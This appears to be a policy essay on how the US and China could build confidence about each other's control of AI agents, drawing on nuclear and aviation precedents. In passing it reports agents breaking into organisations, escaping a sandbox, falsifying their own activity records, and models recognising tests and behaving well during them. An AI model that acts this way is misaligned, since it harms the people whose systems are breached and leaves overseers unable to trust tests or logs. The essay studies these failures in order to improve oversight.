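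Kahn doubts that a hotline would do much about loss of control itself. If an AI system were attacking banks and copying itself onto servers around the world, a call might help the other country protect its banks, but it would not stop the system. He is right about that, but a hotline's main value is in preventing a government from mistaking another country's accident for an act of war, and that alone would make it worth having.

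### What the nuclear agreements required

After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told other countries nothing for more than two days. It made a public announcement only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, and both China and the United States are now parties to it. The convention settles most of the points that the American and Chinese texts leave open.

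| | Convention of 1986 | US-China channel, mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | a release of radioactive material that may cross a border and matter for another state's safety | "incidents", with no public definition |
| Whose accidents | the state's own and those of companies under its jurisdiction or control | not stated |
| Timing | "forthwith" | "promptly", in Bessent's account |
| Contents | time, place and nature of the accident, its known or assumed cause, and how it may develop | not stated |
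| Contacts | an authority named by each state | senior officials |
| Outside body | International Atomic Energy Agency | none announced |
| Status | in force since October 1986 | not operational |

The rule on companies would be especially useful for AI because it makes a government responsible for reporting accidents that private firms cause. The convention also lets a state report an assumed cause and correct it later, so the state cannot easily justify silence by saying its investigation is unfinished. OpenAI reached the same conclusion about partial information only after the Medicare breach.

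The convention also has weaknesses. The reporting state judges for itself whether an accident could "matter for another state's safety", which is a loose threshold. The convention covers reactors of every kind, but notice of accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, so a state can conceal an accident in its weapons program, as the Soviet Union did with the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

The convention also addressed an easier problem. The Swedish authorities could tell from the mixture of radioactive substances that the source was a damaged reactor and not a bomb, so they needed earlier warning but did not have to rely on Moscow's account of what had happened. The evidence from a computer intrusion does not identify the cause quite as clearly, so an AI channel has to make a state's account credible as well as prompt.

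An older agreement comes closer to the AI problem. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or other unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. Because the promise covered unexplained incidents, each government had to notify the other before it knew what had happened. A similar clause for AI would have applied to OpenAI's agents from the first alert that its staff could not explain.

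### Does a channel give attackers an excuse?

A hostile government could break into a rival's systems and, if the rival noticed, use the channel to report the intrusion as an accident. Critics could reasonably say that the channel would give both countries a way to excuse attacks.

An unsupported claim of accident is weak evidence. Suppose that, once the victim has caught them, states responsible for real accidents claim an accident 90 per cent of the time and attackers do so 80 per cent of the time. A victim that first thought the intrusion 67 per cent likely to be deliberate should lower its estimate only to 64 per cent after hearing the claim. Attackers can already make that claim without a channel, and the accidents of 2026 have made it more plausible. A channel mainly gives the victim a place to ask for evidence, and some kinds of evidence are harder for an attacker to supply than others.

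The timing of a notice can help tell an accident from an attack. OpenAI told Australia about a breach that Australia might never have found. A spy would rarely do that, since the victim would close the hole and study the method. Suppose the responsible state gives notice before the victim detects anything in half of accidents but only 2 per cent of attacks. Early notice would then cut the estimated probability of an attack from 67 per cent to about 7 per cent. Timing would help much less after sabotage, such as one that causes a blackout, because the victim would know at once that something had happened.

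The developer's logs can show what task it gave the agent, what commands the agent ran and whether a person stepped in. The victim can compare them with its own records. Services Australia did this after the Medicare breach, checking its records to make sure the agent had done no more than OpenAI described. Anyone who falsified the logs would have to make them match everything the victim had recorded, without knowing exactly what that was.

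But matching logs prove only what the agent did, not that no official asked the company for a task likely to end in a break-in. An attacker could give a poorly contained agent an innocent-looking assignment, such as research on a rival's electricity prices, and hope that it went too far. So the victim would also want to see the agent's other runs. If the same agent had broken into unrelated organisations in many countries while working on unrelated tasks, an accident would be much more likely. OpenAI's list of more than 100 affected organisations is embarrassing, but it supports the case for an accident, because few intelligence services would choose such scattered targets.

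A developer loses time and money by stopping the run and others like it. Stopping is good evidence of an accident if it happens early, while the agent could still gain something for an attacker. An attacker who already has the files gives up little by switching the agent off. A halt is also hard to see from abroad unless the developer lets somebody check.

Compensation can deter a state from falsely calling an attack an accident only if the payment exceeds what the state gained from the attack. That is possible if it stole ordinary data, but unlikely if it stole the plans of an air defence network. Compensation also costs an honest government as much as a dishonest one. Its main use may be to give the paying state a reason to prevent further accidents.

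A state that claims an accident also admits that its control is weak, so its rival can ask what went wrong and what has changed, and expect a better answer each time. If a second "accident" hits the same rival's power companies after the state has promised to fix the problem, the rival has reason to doubt either that the state kept its promise or that the incident was an accident.

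## Commitments that bear on competence

The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), which required Washington and Moscow to report unexplained nuclear incidents, begins with a promise about competence. In Article 1, each side undertakes to maintain and improve its organisational and technical arrangements against the accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Both governments promised to keep working on the locks, guards and procedures that make a mistake less likely, but did not guarantee that no weapon would ever go off by mistake.

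Neither state could check whether the other kept that promise. The agreement provides for no inspections or exchange of data about safeguards, and it requires each state to improve its arrangements only "as it deems necessary". An American official in 1975 could not have learned from the agreement whether Soviet missile crews worked under better rules than in 1971.

Another article required each side to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. This was easier to check, because the other side's radars would probably pick up an unannounced missile. A further agreement between the two governments in May 1988 (reproduced in Russian Life, 2009) reaffirmed the 1971 obligations and extended the notification duty to every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. It still gave neither side a way to inspect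 the other's safeguards.

### Outcomes, practices and capacities

A promise of outcome is about how things will turn out, such as a president's promise that AI will stay under human control. A promise of practice is about what people will do, such as test each model before release, report incidents within three days or stop a training run under stated conditions. A promise of capacity is a government's commitment to build the means to make developers behave, for example by funding an inspectorate and giving it the legal power to halt a training run.

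Diplomats tend to mix commitments to outcomes with commitments to practices. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent's plans for the talks with China listed preserving human control alongside model testing and the incident channel. Human control is an outcome, while the other two could become practices once someone specifies who tests what and who reports to whom.

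A promise of outcome is very hard to check before it fails. In the earlier example, one peaceful state had good engineers and a 4 per cent chance of losing control, while the other had weak engineers and a 16 per cent chance. Suppose these are chances per year, and an observer initially thinks it equally likely to be facing either state. The observer should put the probability of good engineers at only 53 per cent after one year without a disaster, 66 per cent after five and 79 per cent after ten. By then the developers will have replaced their models many times, and a good record with the old models may be weak evidence about the new ones.

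An observer can check practices and capacities before anything goes wrong. Aviation authorities already do this across borders. Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration has assessed whether other countries' regulators, not their airlines, meet international standards, including whether they have adequate laws and enough trained inspectors. In January 2014 it downgraded India without having to wait for an Indian aircraft to crash. Indian airlines then could not add flights to the United States. The agency restored the rating in April 2015, after India had strengthened its regulator.

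An AI inspectorate would leave similar evidence. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the incident channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, in existing safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. A rival can find out whether those posts exist and who fills them.

In the earlier example, a signature alone left the observer's estimate of f at 0.1. Suppose outside auditors then visit, and they find the promised practices in place 80 per cent of the time in the state with good engineers and 40 per cent of the time in the other state. If they find the practices in place, the observer should lower its estimate of f to 0.08 and its total expected harm from 19 to 17.2. If they don't, it should raise f to 0.13 and the total to 21.7. A government that doubts its own engineers therefore has a reason to sign the promise and refuse the auditors.

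The promise also has to be specific. Article 1 of the 1971 agreement concerns practice, but because it required each party to act only "as it deems necessary," it set no standard for judging that practice.

### Five instruments

Four questions help determine what a rival government could learn from a rule or policy. Can a foreign observer see whether anyone complies? Does it bind the companies? Can whoever made it easily withdraw it? Does the practice it calls for reduce failures? The table lists five instruments to which these questions apply.

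| Instrument | What it promises | Kind | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's powers under the EU's AI Act | The Commission may demand documents, test general-purpose models, order a company to withdraw one, and impose fines | capacity | enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and report critical incidents | mostly practice | starts 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
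| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Companies set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside audit and a board committee | practice | signed 29 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate | practice | Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026 |
| Chinese guidelines on AI agents | Developers improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour | practice, loosely worded | issued May 2026 |

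### What a foreign government can see

Illinois will offer foreign readers the most information. It is the third American state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to make them hire an independent auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, assesses the developer's internal controls and describes any material departure from the rules. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain what kind of material it redacted and why.

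So a Chinese official could learn, in 2028 at the earliest, whether OpenAI had followed its own safety procedures, but would learn much less about particular accidents. A developer must report a critical incident to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. The law exempts these reports from public disclosure, and the state's own yearly report, due from 2029, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

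The European Commission can look more deeply, because it may test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, but it has to protect trade secrets. A government outside the EU would mainly notice when the Commission fined a company or ordered a model off the market. If neither happened, that government could not easily tell whether there were no problems or nobody had checked.

Under the White House accord, auditors and internal teams report to a committee of the company's own board, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. That may help the board, but a foreign government would have little more than the company's word that the committee exists.

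China publishes its rules, but there is little public information about whether developers comply with them. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, and that Beijing has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies. Outsiders have got their best view of Chinese models by running and testing them, which is possible because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute could discover this without any commitment from Beijing, but the model's behavior in a British sandbox is only indirect evidence of how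 well Moonshot contains its own agents.

That view may narrow, because on 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban the export of AI that is especially good at escaping sandboxes or copying itself, and would require a licence to export the weights of frontier models. One of its thresholds is training with at least 10²⁶ operations, almost the same as the Illinois law's, so the two countries already use a similar measure to identify models of concern.

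China's Commerce Ministry wants to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). This is a promise about an outcome, and the draft export rules suggest that Beijing takes the risk of AI systems escaping and copying themselves seriously. But banning the sale of such systems abroad does not prevent one from escaping from a laboratory in Hangzhou, and it might leave foreign testers with fewer of the models they most need to examine. Their access will depend largely on how officials use the simplified licences that the draft offers for open-source exports.

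### Whom the rules bind

European law covers companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. The American and Chinese governments could therefore each learn something about the other country's developers from an authority that works for neither. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

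Illinois has weaker penalties, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The audit rules cover only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the penalty for a first violation would be less than 0.2 per cent of any covered company's annual revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) nevertheless argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will run their models in those states as well as everywhere else.

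The Illinois law addresses the kind of failure that affected Hugging Face better than the European Act does. The European duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the market, and the research model that did most of the damage in July was not a product. Illinois requires a developer's framework to cover internal use of frontier models, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and developers must normally send the state a summary of their assessments of that risk every three months. A rival would still learn little about the armed forces, because the European Act exempts military systems and Illinois excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

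The six companies that signed the White House accord promised controls against systems "hacking or accessing technical infrastructure in unintended ways", in the words of Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. This describes the summer's failures well, but the accord is only "morally binding", in President Trump's phrase. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

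Chinese guidelines carry the authority of the regulators who issued them, but the duty to "improve" is almost as loose as Article 1 of the 1971 agreement, and a developer that has improved slightly could claim to have complied. Beijing is also building some capacity to check such claims. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, describes a state-led set of safety tests for large models, though its concerns include data leaks and false answers, which have little to do with losing control of AI.

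The October export proposal has required companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance since the day it was announced. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets this as a way to collect data before deciding what to license. A government that knows what its companies have built is better able to control it and to answer questions from abroad.

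### The price of changing one's mind

Anthropic's pause pledge was an unusually strong promise about practice because it committed the company to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic drew some criticism for the change but paid no fine and did not need a regulator's approval.

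A Chinese official could read all this in public, and most company policies disclose less. The official would also notice that the commitment is conditional. If an American developer will hold back only while it is well ahead, each success by a Chinese developer makes a pause less likely and so raises the chance of an American accident. Beijing can reach that conclusion without doubting Anthropic's sincerity.

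Under the Illinois law, Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge, as long as it explained the change publicly. From 2028, a large developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, but the developer writes that framework and may change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Presidents can reverse themselves about as easily as companies. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists President Biden's 2023 order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Trump abolished the safety review that order had set up, then signed an order in June 2026 reviving the idea, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). A draft in May had given the government 90 days with new frontier models, but after industry objected, the final order allowed 30. A rival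 state that had relied on the original review in 2024 would have lost it within months, and would have little reason to expect the new one to last.

Legislation is harder to undo. Illinois lawmakers would have to repeal their Act, or Congress would have to override it. In the EU, the European Parliament and member governments would have to agree to take powers from the Commission. They might do so, but a rival would see the bill before it passed.

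Chinese regulators can rewrite a guideline without any such vote, but so far they have moved in one direction. A September 2024 safety framework was the first to say that AI might compete with humans for control. The 2025 version sharpened that scenario and added a principle of preventing loss of control, and the May 2026 guidelines turned part of this into instructions for developers. This record is better evidence of steady priorities than any single text, but it doesn't show much about whether the engineers can carry them out.

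### Do the rules only produce paperwork?

A critic could accept everything above and still doubt that such rules make anyone safer. The critic would expect developers to hire compliance staff and auditors to check only that the required procedures were documented. A foreign government could then receive orderly records from a laboratory that was still badly run.

An example from aviation supports this view. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. The American regulator had certified the aircraft, leaving much of the work to Boeing's employees. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee that investigated the crashes, complained in 2020 that the aircraft had complied with the rules without being safe.

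The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows how a required inspection can reveal a danger that an operator's paperwork has obscured. In 2001, after other plants had reported cracks in fittings on the lids of their reactor vessels, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told operators to check for the same fault. Davis-Besse's operator sent written answers that made its earlier inspections sound more thorough than they had been, and won a delay of several weeks before it had to inspect the lid. When workers examined it in early 2002, they found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel, leaving a liner less than a centimetre thick to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. In 2006 the operator agreed to pay $28 million over its employees' false statements.

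The file was wrong for months, but the required inspection found the hole before the liner broke. The inspection worked because it required somebody to look at the steel, and because the regulator had acted on reports of small cracks elsewhere.

By that standard, the Commission's power to test models is worth more than an audit of documents. The Illinois law requires the auditor to judge a developer's compliance and the quality of its internal controls, but not to test a model or read the records of what agents did. METR read such records at OpenAI and found that agents had falsified some of them, which an auditor who checked only that OpenAI kept records would have missed.

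The definition of an incident that the Illinois General Assembly adopted would also let most small failures go unreported. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but such a risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer counts only in narrow circumstances that show materially greater catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach would almost certainly fall outside this definition, and lawyers could argue either way about the attack on Hugging Face. Developers would therefore have no duty to report many of the failures from which a regulator or a rival could learn with the least harm done.

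A stricter rule might have changed the course of that attack. After the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's staff relied on their own judgement and let the test continue. A rule that any unauthorised internet connection halts a test until an outside inspector agrees to restart it would have stopped the agents two weeks before the break-in. It might only have delayed them, since the inspector could have misunderstood the problem too.

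Even so, a government could promise such a rule, put it into law, pay for the inspectors and publish the number of halts every three months. A rival could compare those figures with what it sees on its own networks. If American agents kept turning up on Chinese servers while Washington reported no halts, Beijing would know that the rule wasn't working, even if the auditors had reported that it was.

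## Exchanging safety information and testing together

A government can read its rival's safety rules and count intrusions on its own networks, but it still has to guess what happens inside the rival's laboratories. The rival can help by handing over documents, giving a demonstration, disclosing its record of failures or letting outsiders check its work. The table ranks these kinds of evidence from most to least informative.

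| Evidence of competence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checking | whether the rival's own account is true | anything the checkers could not see or did not understand |
| Track record, including near misses | how often controls fail in ordinary work | failures that nobody noticed, or how the next model will behave |
| Live demonstration | that a control works on one system on one day | whether staff use it when nobody is watching |
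| Documented process | whether someone has thought about the problem | whether anyone follows the procedure |

The order is a rule of thumb, since an honest record of failures is worth more than a careless inspection.

Serious accidents are too rare for an observer to learn much from them, so near misses are useful evidence. In the earlier example, ten years without a loss of control raised the probability that a state had good engineers from 50 to only 79 per cent. A near miss is an event in which one control fails but something else prevents serious harm. If there are ten near misses for every loss of control, a state with good engineers averages 0.4 a year and a state with weak engineers 1.6. If near misses happen independently of one another, a single year without any should raise the probability of good engineers from 50 to 77 per cent, almost as much as ten years without a loss of control.

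That works only if the state notices its near misses and admits them. A state that reports none may have the worst monitoring. The United States encourages pilots to admit their mistakes by letting them report in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. The aviation regulator also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional mistake that a pilot reports promptly.

In a demonstration, the host chooses the system, the staff and the day. Documents are even easier to prepare, but an expert can learn something from what they leave out. For example, after the summer of 2026, a containment plan that did not mention outside contractors would worry anyone who had read about Irregular.

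### How governments review each other's reactors

After Chernobyl, governments wanted to know whether other countries ran their reactors safely, but few wanted foreign inspectors with authority over their own. They settled on the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), which covers civilian nuclear power plants on land. The United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan are all parties. Its reviews run in cycles of about three years:

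1. Each government writes a national report on how it meets each article, including those on staff training, emergency plans and the independence of its regulator.
2. Other governments read the report and send written questions, which the author answers before the review meeting.
3. At the meeting in Vienna, governments divide into groups that mix large and small nuclear programmes. Each presents its report and takes questions from the rest of its group.
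4. The group records good practices and remaining challenges, and the government explains in its next report what it has done about the challenges.

The debates are confidential, and a government may withhold information to protect national security or commercial secrets. The convention does not provide for plant inspections or penalties.

There is little evidence that review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety changes what a reluctant government does. The convention requires each party to keep its regulator effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and Japan went through four review meetings between 1999 and 2008 without changing this. It set up an independent regulator only in 2012, after the meltdowns at Fukushima. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia did close their oldest Soviet-designed reactors,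 but the European Union had made that a condition of membership.

The reviews are probably better at informing governments than at changing their behavior. Every three years, a government's experts must explain their safety system to people who run similar ones and can tell when an answer is evasive. A Chinese regulator could learn something about American competence from a vague reply, even if the US government never acted on the question.

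### How operators review each other

Nuclear reactor operators have a more thorough system, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators from both sides of the Cold War founded in Moscow in May 1989. Indian and Pakistani operators both belong to it, despite the hostility between their governments.

For a WANO review, a team of experienced staff from other operators spends two or three weeks at a plant. They watch crews handle simulated emergencies, follow maintenance workers, inspect equipment and interview people at every level. They compare what they see with WANO's written standards and check the facts with their hosts as they go. At the end, they tell the plant's managers what needs to improve, and a smaller team returns about two years later to see whether it has. WANO keeps the report confidential, which gives managers less reason to hide problems but also prevents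 foreign governments from reading it.

Members' safety figures improved after the reviews began. In 1990, reactors had nearly two unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, and twenty years later they had well under one. But regulators also became stricter over those years, and operators replaced old equipment and had a financial interest in keeping their reactors running. Since nearly every operator joined, there is no good comparison group for isolating the effect of the reviews.

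An American case shows more clearly how such a review can work. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, on which WANO is largely modelled, had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the government regulator shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the company's directors that the company's restart plan was inadequate, and the two most senior executives soon left. The institute's criticism seems to have had the most effect after the regulator closed the plant.

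Peer reviewers can also miss problems. Tokyo Electric Power, a WANO member that owned the Fukushima plant, admitted in 2002 that it had falsified safety records for years. A former General Electric inspector had alerted the government. Before 2011, WANO's reviewers concentrated on how staff ran a plant and paid little attention to its design, including whether it could survive a large tsunami. Afterwards, WANO made its reviews broader and more frequent.

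AI developers have some of the same reasons as reactor operators to let peers inspect their work. An accident anywhere can turn the public against a whole industry, as when Italy closed its reactors after Chernobyl. But reactor operators seldom compete with foreign operators for customers, whereas OpenAI and Moonshot sell to the same programmers. A visiting engineer could take home a training method. The visitors might also know no better than their hosts what adequate control requires. A peer review mainly measures relative competence, so two leading laboratories could sincerely approve each other's controls even if both sets were inadequate.

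### Joint tests of AI models

Governments have tried testing AI models together on a small scale. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

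| Results published | What members tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | one openly available Meta model, on academic knowledge, invented answers and several languages | small differences in how testers set up the same test changed the scores |
| June 2025 | two models in ten languages, on harmful requests and attempts to get round safeguards | safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and automated graders needed human checks |
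| July 2025 | AI agents, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking | settings such as the number of attempts affected results, and testers had to read the agents' records to interpret the scores |

The members were mostly testing their own methods. None of the exercises examined whether a developer could contain its agents, so they provide little evidence about the kind of failure that reached Hugging Face. But two countries that can't get the same score from the same model should not trust each other's safety figures much, and joint exercises are an easy way to discover such discrepancies.

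China was not a founding member, and the published exercises list no Chinese participant. 界面's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reports that on 16 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, objected to closed, exclusive groups and ideological dividing lines in AI. She was answering a question about a declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, not about the testing network, though her complaint could apply to both.

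### What a passed test is worth

Test results can mislead even when both sides report them honestly. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is unsafe. Safe models always pass a certain test, and the test catches 80 per cent of unsafe ones. A pass should then lower the observer's estimate to about 2 per cent. If unsafe models can detect the test and behave well during it, so that it catches only 20 per cent of them, a pass should lower the estimate only to about 8 per cent.

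This has already limited what outside testers can conclude. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, describes a preliminary examination by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model's output mentioned the possibility of being in a test so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, as when one of Anthropic's models broke into a real organisation in 2026 while treating the situation as a simulation.

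A model can also be too capable for a test to measure. The same system card reports that Opus 4.6 had saturated Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, meaning that it scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show how much more it could do. A rival that reads such a score learns the minimum the model can do, but not how much hacking ability the developer's containment would have to withstand.

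Testers can make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from records of real work, and they can write more difficult tasks. Both take time, and the next model may be ready before they finish. Test results are therefore most useful to a rival alongside evidence about how the developer would cope if the results were wrong, such as who watches the agents and how quickly the agents can be stopped.

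### Showing control without giving away secrets

A developer cannot show that it can contain a dangerous agent without revealing that it has one. Its rival learns what the agent can do and how it is contained, including any weak points in the containment that the rival could attack.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) compares four areas of possible cooperation: ways of verifying claims about AI, shared protocols and best practices, technical infrastructure, and evaluations of models. For each area, it assesses whether working together would advance dangerous capabilities overall, strengthen the rival, expose sensitive information, or create opportunities for harm, such as tampering with shared software.

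Verification and shared protocols are the best areas for cooperation, because two countries can work on how to check a claim, or agree on the steps to take before a release, without exchanging models. Evaluations are riskier, especially those of a model's ability to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues point out that these draw on sensitive national security information, which could leak to the other side. Even a good test question about how to build a weapon reveals some of that information.

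The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has dealt with a similar problem by testing laboratories on samples whose contents it keeps secret. A laboratory has about two weeks to identify the relevant chemicals, and only laboratories that keep doing well may analyse samples from the organisation's inspections. Chinese, Russian and American laboratories have all qualified without having to reveal anything about their countries' weapons.

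Something similar seems possible with AI. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers and their co-authors trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. China and the United States could each hide a fault in an old or openly available model and give it to the other's testers. The country with doubts would then set the problem, which removes much of the host's advantage in a live demonstration. The test would show how well a country's testers can find faults, though the country could still ignore their findings.

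### Can knowing more make a race more dangerous?

The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggests that some information is better left unshared. In a simple version with two competitors, each one's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A competitor's score is its capability minus the level of safety it chooses, and the higher score wins. As before, the winner's level of safety is its chance of avoiding disaster. Each competitor values only its own safe victory, so it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

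If neither side knows its own capability or its rival's, each does best by choosing a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the side that is behind has nothing to lose and would cut its safety to zero for a chance of winning. To stay ahead, the leader must then keep its safety level no higher than its lead, so with a lead of 0.1 the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent.

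Knowing the capabilities sometimes increases safety. A leader that knows it is more than 0.5 ahead, which happens a quarter of the time, chooses more safety than it would without that knowledge. Less hostility also allows more safety. If each competitor valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, a leader with a lead of 0.1 could choose a safety level of 0.2.

The result is a reason to be careful about sharing scores that show how capable a model is. It applies much less to methods for testing containment, which a country can describe without revealing how far ahead it is. Real governments are also never as ignorant as the competitors in the first case, because developers publish many of their results.

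Governments do not necessarily act on such results. Zilan Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have consistently scored behind American ones in various evaluations over the past year, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. If she is right, more scores might do little to speed up or calm the race. A leader's confidence may matter more. Kyle Chan told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that Trump's belief in an American lead gives him more leeway to approve talks with China.

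### What Bessent announced

In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would involve developers' work more than the talks he outlined after Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Semafor reported that the best practices he described then were meant to keep models away from "nonstate actors".

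The exchange is part of a dialogue the two governments hold through their trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry confirmed a first session in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. According to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led that session, and the two sides set the next for 27 November. Public reports do not make clear whether the November session took place, and neither government is known to have given the other a testing method.

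Testing may matter less to Beijing than to Bessent. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed three subjects for the November dialogue: a shared classification of risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for other countries. It did not propose pre-release testing. A shared classification would still help testers, because it includes deciding which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

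Reuters mentioned no progress on testing in its report on Bessent's CNBC interview after the Shenzhen summit. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

An exchange of best practices would, on its own, show each side only the other's documented processes, which are the weakest evidence in the ranking. It would be more informative if each side then used the other's method on the same openly available model and compared results, or if each had to answer written questions, as governments do under the nuclear convention.

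### The case against talking to China

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and thought a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted details, while Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported talks. Semafor also noted a New York Times report that Anthropic had refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its model Mythos.

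Recent history partly supports the sceptics. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. The Americans raised misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and no second round followed. Talks attached to trade negotiations could stop just as easily over tariffs or chips. The White House is also unlikely to turn shared practices into shared rules, since Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

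Blumenthal's fear of theft is a good reason not to give Chinese testers an unreleased American model, but a much weaker reason not to discuss test methods, many of which American developers already publish. Trust is also less of an obstacle than he suggests, because a country can try a rival's method on a model in which it has planted a fault, and discard the method if it misses the fault.

A harder objection is that Beijing could send its best testers to the talks while its companies carried on as before. American officials would think well of a few experts but know no more about Chinese laboratories. China could suspect the same of the Americans, whose companies have signed only a voluntary accord.

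At least some people on the Chinese side are interested in going further. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report on a forum in Hong Kong, describes Chinese experts who rejected American calls to slow AI development but favoured cooperating with the United States on safety. One of them, Gong Ke, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Compulsory reports would be more useful to a rival than another exchange of documents, because they would start to give Chinese developers the track record they lack.

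## Helping a rival make its AI safer

Assistance can lower f, the chance that the rival loses control, even if it changes nobody's beliefs. For example, if American engineers showed a Chinese laboratory how to keep its agents off the internet during tests, fewer Chinese agents would break into American computers, even if nobody in Washington knew about the help. A pledge of peaceful use or an exchange of documents, by contrast, mostly changes what the other side believes.

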